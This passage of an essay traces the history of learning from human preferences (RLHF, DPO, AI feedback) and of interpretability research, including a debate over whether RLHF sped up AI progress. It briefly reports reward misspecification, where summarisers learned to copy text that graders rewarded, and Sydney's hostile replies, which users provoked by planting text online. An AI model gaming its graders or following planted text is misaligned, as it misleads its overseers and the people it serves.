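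| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Good in some games, well short of the true score in others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
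| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

The researchers themselves judged the backflips, the one-legged running and the driving. Contractors made most of the other comparisons, working from a description of one or two sentences and spending three to five seconds on each pair. In Enduro, a racing game, human judgements worked better than the game's own score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, however, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

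Asking people for comparisons throughout training was also important. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

### What was new and what was scale

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour's group, *APRIL* (2012) and a 2014 successor, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson's. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. An outside survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), likewise treats their paper as an extension of earlier preference-based methods.

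| Work | What the judge supplies | What the program learns | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Approval or disapproval | Expected approval for each action | Cheaper learning, teaching by lay people |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Ranking of whole demonstrations | A score for policies | Robot swarms without simulators |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Ranking of actions, derived from a known reward | A ranking of actions | More types of feedback |
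| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Choice between short clips, simulated | A policy like the expert's | Behaviour that is hard to specify or demonstrate |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Choice between trajectories | A reward for reinforcement learning | Less hand-tuning of rewards |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Choice between short clips | A reward, using deep networks | Complex goals, misalignment |

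Every major component of the 2017 method has a precedent in the table except the deep networks, which made a large practical difference. Akrour's group had earlier worked with systems that could move in about four independent ways, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features picked by a programmer. The OpenAI paper dealt with simulated robots that could move in dozens of ways, and with Atari games for which nobody had picked features.

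Short clips made the larger scale affordable. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but used less than ten times as much human time, because Akrour's experts had to judge whole runs. Christiano's team estimated the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for the computing. When the two costs are that close, reducing the number of comparisons further gains little.

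Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many of those working on alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the small scale of the experiments that Wirth and colleagues describe. The idea of learning a reward from preferences already existed, but the safety-motivated researchers showed that it was practical with deep networks when few other people seem to have expected it to be.

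### From games to text

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback, as Wilson had. His manager, Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Once the method worked on games and robots, Christiano wanted to try it on language models, which he thought were the most important place to study it.

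In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a first prototype using LSTMs, the kind of network common in language models before the transformer, but the results did not look good enough to justify a larger version. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and, by about the end of that year, a prototype of amplification, a technique in which people use AI systems to help them judge difficult work. He later called both plans about 2.5 times too optimistic. The first plan allowed about 12 months from mid-2017, and OpenAI's paper on language models appeared after about 27.

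Some of that time went on organisation and engineering. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a plan to start from RLHF and go on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it had to build much of its own infrastructure while other people at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. A working method for learning from preferences existed by June 2017, but the failed prototype suggests that the available language models were also a bottleneck, because they weren't good enough to make the method worthwhile.

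The team published their first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. A person read the beginning of a text and four possible continuations, and picked the best. The team trained a reward model, a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, to predict that choice. They used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four.

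Text presented a problem that games had not. A language model that pursues a reward without restraint may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues trained the model on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The model in training assigns the answer a probability of π(y|x), and the original model assigns it ρ(y|x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. This is called a KL penalty because its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

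Suppose β is 0.1, the value they used for summarising news, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a fluent answer that scores 1.5. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.2. If the new model is a billion times as likely as the original to write a string of gibberish that scores 2, the penalty is about 2.07 and the reward falls slightly below zero. Training therefore favours the fluent answer, even though the gibberish had the higher score.

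The KL penalty came from outside the safety community's work. Ziegler and colleagues took it from two papers led by Natasha Jaques, one of which described training models with rewards based on music theory.

With 5,000 comparisons, the team trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's about 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant opening remarks. In their summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied.

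The contractors nevertheless preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts. They may have been rewarding copying without noticing, because copying is an easy way to be accurate and checking for copied text is a quick way to judge accuracy. The reward model had learned what the contractors rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted, a small and harmless case of the problem that had drawn Christiano to the subject.

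The paper justifies the work partly on capability grounds, arguing that imitating examples is not enough to correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. It also justifies the work on safety grounds, presenting the experiments as a step towards amplification and debate, which require people and machines to communicate in ordinary language.

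Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. In 2020 Stiennon and others published a follow-up on summarisation, and Christiano writes that this work refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members of the team then began to apply the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which split off into a separate team and produced InstructGPT in 2022. Christiano had left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, had replaced him.

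InstructGPT added a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers, before the reward model and reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried this order in 2019. Their model copied less and got the best automatic scores, but it made more factual errors than the models that copied more. The three-stage sequence then became the standard form of RLHF, and OpenAI used a version of it for ChatGPT.

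### Parallel work on translation, summaries and dialogue

Researchers in language processing had been applying reinforcement learning to text for years, usually with automatic rewards. In translation, the most common reward was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person. Several groups then tried to use human judgement, and Ziegler and colleagues discuss four of their papers.

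Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber released a paper on translation in July 2017, only a month after OpenAI's paper on clips, so OpenAI's paper is unlikely to have prompted theirs. They trained a translation system by reinforcement learning on simulated human ratings, which they made by distorting BLEU scores to imitate the errors and inconsistencies of human raters. They shared OpenAI's goal of learning from human reactions, but had not yet tested their method with real raters.

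Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler went further in 2018 by using actual human evaluations of translations. They learned a reward from evaluations of existing translations, whereas the later OpenAI system could keep asking people about new output. As their title, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, indicates, they had a practical question, which was whether such judgements are consistent enough to learn from. Riezler also had a connection to the older tradition, as Wirth and colleagues thank him, among others, for discussions that greatly influenced their survey.

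Jaques and her co-authors (2019) trained a dialogue system on implicit preferences, meaning signs of approval in the conversation rather than explicit choices between answers. They used a modified form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each possible action, and kept the system close to the original model with the KL penalty that OpenAI borrowed.

Florian Böhm and colleagues (2019) came closest. They learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and then optimised it by reinforcement learning, which is the central loop of RLHF applied to text. Ziegler and colleagues, who used one of the same collections of news articles, describe this as concurrent work that examines the learned reward in more detail than their own paper does. Their paper added a wider range of tasks, the collection of new judgements during training, more data, and large pretrained language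 models for both the reward and the policy. The title of Böhm's paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, suggests that the aim was simply to improve summarisation. Three of Böhm's team, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych, also wrote a separate 2019 paper on using preferences to produce summaries interactively.

All four papers address problems in translation, summarisation or dialogue, and they are good evidence that interest in human feedback for text extended well beyond the safety community by 2019. They are weaker evidence that the idea was invented independently, because Kreutzer, Jaques and Böhm published one or two years after the 2017 paper and had time to learn from it. OpenAI's lead also looks narrower in 2019 than in 2017. It lay mostly in the size of the pretrained models and in the ambition to build one general method instead of a better summariser.

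### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now one of several stages in making a language model, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Developers also often use AI judges, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, a language model receives a conversation and two possible replies, then outputs only "A" or "B" according to a single principle.

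Researchers have also trained policies without a separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the form of the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the exponential of each clip's total reward with a power of the policy's probability of producing that trajectory. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons.

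## Whether language models would have been trained on human preferences anyway

The best-documented argument about this question took place in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano had just published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied in the comments. They disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and about who else would have developed the method.

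### The two positions

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. ChatGPT succeeded, he argued, because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users instead of serving developers, made it easy to try, and released it when few people realised how good language models had become. In his view, a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and the public would have realised how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this account ChatGPT brought that realisation forward by less than four months.

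Habryka was "very confused" by this, because he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, someone outside the safety community should have built it between the two releases. The only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He said the releases were a year and a half apart, but the gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument because competitors had more time.

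He also thought that defenders of RLHF had been inconsistent. They had told him earlier that RLHF would not remove an obstacle to selling language models, because if it did, commercial researchers would be working on it. Yet they had also justified their own work on RLHF by saying that it might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped, and that the benefit came from starting early. His position is coherent if RLHF was useful to safety researchers at a time when companies still needed better models before they could sell products. But if companies needed RLHF instead, starting early sped up products as well as safety research.

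### What the estimates measure

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano objected that if every other cause were credited as generously, the credit would add up to far more than the total. Habryka then explained that he had put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, assumed that it could vary by about 50%, and attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. His $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT is between 8% and 20% of the amount attributed to products.

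Habryka's figure is more modest than those percentages suggest. The variances of independent causes add up, and if the typical variation is $50–125 billion, an effect of $10 billion accounts for between (10/125)² = 0.6% and (10/50)² = 4% of the variance. That leaves at least 96% for other causes, so the objection about sums doesn't refute the estimate. Another participant doubted the total instead, and guessed that the major technology companies would together invest about $50 billion that year.

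Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% in the total. He guessed that this would bring forward AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, so he gave it three to five times the weight. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

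| What is removed | Whose estimate | AGI arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT, with no replacement | Calculated from Habryka's figures | At least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from Habryka's view that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano's "few days" covers only his own part in the work, which is much smaller. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and 0.2–0.3% of four years is three or four days. The two men therefore disagree less than "days" and "months" suggest. They differ by a factor of about four to eight on the one event they both estimated. Neither had data for converting dollars into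 weeks. Christiano also said that the better argument against the safety community concerned its part in training language models at all, not RLHF.

### OpenAI's own supervised model

The closest thing to an experiment is a pair of models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model outputs that graders had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's graders, called only text-davinci-003 a true RLHF model in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

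Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested the supervised model and the RLHF model on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, such as reading comprehension and identifying names in a text. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most tasks, but worse at classifying the sentiment of a text and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without directly making the model better at the tasks. OpenAI's list of models, which a blogger copied into *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), likewise described the supervised model as having "similar capabilities". The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Leike as saying that the new model scored higher with human graders "without being fundamentally more capable".

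These tests support Christiano on capability, but most of them have a single right answer, which is not where a chatbot's appeal lies. OpenAI found that its customers used its models for classification and question answering only about 18% of the time, and for open-ended writing and brainstorming 57% of the time. Users' impressions varied. One participant in the thread, who worked with the models most days, noticed the big improvement when the supervised model arrived. Another had run small Turing tests on that model with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

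The supervised model may also have depended on RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus admitted spending months telling people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" before learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on it. A reader commented below the post that Leike, when asked, had said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, the supervised model was partly an imitation of RLHF's results and would not have been quite the same without it.

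FeedME also depended on human judgement, since graders chose the samples. Some participants in the Christiano thread counted repeated rounds of sampling, grading and imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. Language models could therefore have been trained on human preferences by a simpler method, even if the 2017 algorithm had never been developed.

For most of 2022, OpenAI's customers used models trained by supervised learning on graded answers. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for developers. It presented RLHF as the core technique, but disclosed in a footnote that the versions on sale were trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". These models were evidently good enough to sell, and Janus's mistake suggests that even close observers could not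 easily tell them from models trained with RLHF.

### What InstructGPT beat

Ngo rejects Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done nearly as well. When he quotes the result for the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT in *What just happened?*, he says in brackets that the 175-billion-weight model it beat had been through supervised fine-tuning, and cites the first figure in the research paper. If he were right, RLHF would have enabled a model to beat one more than a hundred times its size that had been trained with the main alternative, supervised fine-tuning.

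*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its small InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, both with and without a helpful prompt. Neither the abstract nor the list of main findings claims that it beat the 175-billion-weight supervised model. The confusion comes from the paper's figure, which plots how often graders preferred each model to the supervised one. The researchers used that model as a common yardstick because its performance was near the middle of the range. The caption names plain GPT-3 as the model that the small one beat, and the text adds that these two have the same architecture and differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data.

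The paper still contains evidence for RLHF. Among models of the same size, graders ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the supervised model, and ranked the models trained with RLHF highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prompt 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt.

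The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of how much the prompt contributed. It converts a win rate p into a difference in reward of ln[p/(1 − p)]:

- Against plain GPT-3: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73
- Against GPT-3 with a prompt: ln(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.90

On this scale, an hour or two of prompt-writing closed nearly half the gap. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together closed the rest, so RLHF contributed, but much less than the headline comparison implies.

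Barnes cautioned that graders probably overrate a model trained on graders' judgements. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by hiring people who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar graders 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the graders they had learned from. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. However, the new graders came from the same two suppliers and may have shared preferences, such as a taste for cautious answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had taught the model to hedge too much. Ngo says the caveat doesn't change his point much, but his mistake about the baseline does weaken that point.

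Training the paper's largest model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. About 40 contractors provided the human data. Any company that could afford a large language model could also afford RLHF, so competitors lacked conviction or know-how rather than money.

### Sydney and LaMDA

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. It soon became known by its internal name, Sydney, and notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka returned to the thread, citing Sydney as new evidence. Relying on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, he argued that Microsoft had spent a few months training Sydney with the next best technique after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable".

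Gwern argues that Sydney lacked RLHF, citing its behaviour, including a tendency to repeat itself, and its rushed development, but this isn't certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the system needed more training. However, a later New Yorker article drawing on Microsoft sources listed RLHF among the safety measures, though it may have mixed up early and later versions. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggested that Microsoft might have attached an existing RLHF system to a newer language model, where it failed to work. Sydney probably did not receive the full RLHF training that OpenAI gave its own chatbots, but no public record confirms this.

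Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it differed from ChatGPT in other ways. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, the model that OpenAI showed Microsoft in summer 2022 was significantly more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Sydney also read web pages while composing its answers, so users could try to provoke it by planting text online. Calling Sydney "unviable" was too strong, because Microsoft kept the product running with a limit on conversation length.

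Another participant in the thread replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's dialogue model LaMDA were both trained without RLHF and repeated themselves less. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, Google's approach was to add a large amount of dialogue to the training text, including 1.12 billion conversations. Google also paid people to rate LaMDA's replies, and trained the model to predict those ratings and choose among its own candidate answers. LaMDA is good evidence that a company could build a fluent chatbot without RLHF, although it still depended on human judgement. It is weaker evidence about what the public would have accepted, because Google gave few outsiders access to it before ChatGPT was released.

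One participant suggested that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but has a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. This would explain why OpenAI's two models showed little difference on standard tests, while a company worried about its reputation might still care a lot about using RLHF. RLHF would also matter less to somebody who generates five drafts and keeps the best than to a company running a search engine for millions of users, which can't ignore the failures. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

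### Who else would have built it

Habryka was wrong that no other major lab had an RLHF pipeline. DeepMind published Sparrow, its RLHF chatbot, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Irving led Sparrow after leading the corresponding work at OpenAI, so Sparrow is no more independent than Anthropic's pipeline.

DeepMind had used RLHF even earlier, outside chatbots. Ngo recalls that in 2018 and 2019 researchers there combined it with imitation to train characters in virtual worlds to follow spoken or written instructions. He, Leike and Miljan Martic did some of this work on the safety team in 2019, and a larger group later took up similar projects. So a group with broader aims was willing to use the method, although the people who brought it to DeepMind were again safety researchers.

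Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had expected Sparrow to fail because using reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". After it succeeded, he concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His doubts are useful evidence about timing, because he ran one of the world's leading reinforcement learning laboratories and was unlikely to have ordered a team to try a method he didn't expect to work. His conclusion is less useful, because he was comparing RLHF with raw language models, which he had found uninteresting to talk to, rather than with good supervised training.

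Christiano thought Schulman was the person most likely to have invented RLHF independently. Schulman had specialised in reinforcement learning, led the development of PPO, and turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman mainly wanted to make useful things. Habryka thought Schulman's concern for safety would have kept him away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial products.

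Schulman co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but his main work was on reinforcement learning. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. That argument attracted several safety-motivated colleagues. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already used RLHF and a question-and-answer format.

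Schulman probably had the interest and skill to arrive at something like RLHF without a safety motive. WebGPT doesn't prove this, because by then he was working with the people who had already made RLHF work on text. WebGPT also got its best results without reinforcement learning, by having the model write many answers and using a reward model to select one. This suggests that the human comparisons were more important than the algorithm.

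### How long the delay might have been

In the bottleneck model, a method is adopted only once it is ready, language models are good enough and there is demand for the product. By Christiano's account, RLHF for text was ready for products in about 2020. The base model for the GPT-3.5 series was available by early 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. The method was therefore ready about two years before there were good enough models and a suitable product, which favours Christiano's position.

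How long other researchers would have needed depends on when they would have started. Irving's team began in 2018 and had a production-ready method about two years later. The table is based on the assumptions that others would also have taken two years and that the chatbot could not have succeeded without RLHF.

| When others begin | RLHF ready | Delay to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| After GPT-3's release, mid-2020 | Mid-2022 | None |
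| After Google and others fine-tune models on instructions, autumn 2021 | Autumn 2023 | About 1 year |
| After a supervised chatbot disappoints users, early 2023 | Early 2025 | Just over 2 years |

Schulman's interests make the first row possible, but Hassabis's scepticism and the lack of any clearly independent project count against it. Two years may be too long for the later rows, because newcomers would have had better models and a stronger commercial incentive. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after the InstructGPT paper came out, said that even people interested purely in capabilities should take notice of a hundredfold saving in size. Others would have quickly imitated such a result once it was published, but someone still had to obtain it first.

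If RLHF was indispensable, a delay of somewhere between nothing and a year or so seems most likely. But a company would not have needed to wait for RLHF if something else was good enough. The date on which a method is ready is then

method ready = min(RLHF ready, adequate substitute ready)

Supervised training on graded answers was in commercial use by January 2022. If it was good enough for a chatbot, removing RLHF would not have delayed ChatGPT, though ChatGPT would have misbehaved more often. The main uncertainty is whether that misbehaviour would have put the public off. The only large-scale test of this was Sydney, which was run unusually carelessly.

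### Substitutes since 2023

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy under that objective is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

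where ρ is the original model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels. This leaves

P(A over B) = σ(β ln[π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)] − β ln[π(B|x)/ρ(B|x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose β is 0.1, and the model in training is four times as likely as the original to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. The difference is 0.1 × ln 8, about 0.21, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 55%. If the person did choose A, training adjusts the model to raise this figure, much as in supervised learning.

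DPO shows that developers can train models on preferences without the most complicated part of RLHF. But it is poor evidence that they would have done so in 2022, because its inventors derived it from RLHF's objective and it still needs preference comparisons.

With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of people. Christiano mentioned in the thread that future models might predict human judgements well enough to make new data unnecessary. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, had already used a model to judge which answers were less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. AI feedback requires a capable judge, and developers usually trained their judges on human preferences.

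Of the three, training on checkable rewards, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, depends least on human preferences, because nobody has to express one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained this way without prior supervised fine-tuning. Its score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a final round of training that included reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

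Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a rough comparison between preference training and training on checkable rewards. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preferences judged mainly by an AI model, then training on checkable rewards. For the version with 8 billion weights, DPO raised the average score across a range of tests from about 60 to 64, and checkable rewards added less than one point. On a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, DPO raised the score from about 12% to 34%. The relative gains would be very different for a model like R1, whose developers used far more computing power to train on checkable tasks.

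Preference training therefore still matters most for the qualities that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, while checkable rewards have driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. In the 2026 discussion below *What just happened?*, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge, wrote that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He still thought that companies compete mainly on intelligence and only secondarily on alignment. If so, without early RLHF, chatbots might have been cruder for a year or two, but the later gains from checkable rewards would have depended much less on RLHF.

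## Interpretability: older methods and what safety-motivated researchers added

The argument about RLHF depends on guesses about who else would have built it. Interpretability requires less guesswork, because academics with other motives had already published versions of most of the techniques now associated with the safety community. It's harder to say what safety-motivated researchers added, but they made some technical contributions and drew many more people into the field.

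### Explaining image classifiers

In the mid-2010s, most interpretability research on neural networks dealt with images. Karen Simonyan and two colleagues at Oxford published the basic saliency map for deep networks in 2014. It measures how much the network's score S for a class, such as "dog", changes when the value x of one pixel changes slightly:

importance = |∂S/∂x|

If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the pixel's importance is 5. The map shows important pixels as bright and pixels that don't affect the score as dark.

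LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to a network's internals. The program hides random parts of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the network's output for similar images. The largest weights show which parts mattered most. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted this classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and 3 trusted it afterwards.

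SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value to divide credit for an output among the features of the input. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 50% chance of getting a loan. For one applicant, knowing only their income raises this to 70%, knowing only their debts lowers it to 40%, and knowing both gives 55%. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after debts, so its share is the average, 17.5. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 15 if they come after income, so their share is −12.5. The shares add up to 5 points, the difference between 50% and 55%.

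Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2017, identifies what individual neurons detect. It marks the parts of many images where a neuron is most active and compares them with outlines people have drawn around objects. If the marked region covers 200 pixels, a lamp covers 300, and they share 100, the overlap is 100 of the 400 pixels in either region, or 25%. Bau's team called a neuron a lamp detector if the overlap across all the images was above 4%.

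These researchers mostly wanted to know whether people could trust a model's decisions, and by 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding explainable AI. But saliency maps were losing credibility. In 2018 a group that included several Google researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

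Olah was working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, during this period. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he recalls that many colleagues there were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". By his account, he chose the name "mechanistic" to set his work apart, so that sceptical machine learning researchers would give it a second look. He wasn't distinguishing it from research on language models, which used quite different methods.

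### Looking inside language models

Researchers were analysing neural networks for language long before the deep learning boom. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences, and found that its internal states for nouns formed one cluster and those for verbs another. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveyed a second, already large wave of such work. Much of it examined how networks represent the linguistic concepts that engineers had once built into their systems by hand.

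The standard tool was the probe. As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, or activations, for each word. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something about the word from this list:

P(noun) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain information about which words are nouns. By 2016 several groups were using probes to look for sentence structure.

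A probe can also mislead, because it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang at Stanford proposed checking for this by giving every word an arbitrary label and training a probe to predict it. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels, most of its success could come from memorising words.

Other researchers studied attention. Kevin Clark and colleagues (2019) found attention heads in Google's BERT model that linked verbs to their objects. In the same year Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in one part of a translation system and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, because the translations depended mainly on a few specialised heads. Others studied single neurons. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive, and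 by fixing its value they could make the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. They were studying how models learn useful representations of text, not safety.

This community was growing before the Circuits thread began in March 2020. The first BlackboxNLP workshop on natural language processing (NLP), held in October 2018, received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). The workshop was meant to bring together people who took ideas from linguistics, psychology and neuroscience. ACL, the leading NLP conference, gave interpretability its own track in the main programme in 2020.

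Part of this growth came from the growth of language processing as a whole. ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) shows that submissions to the whole conference rose from 1,544 to 3,429 in two years. But having its own track was also a sign of interpretability's status, not only its size. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many researchers in the area had previously struggled to find an audience.

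### Circuits and induction heads

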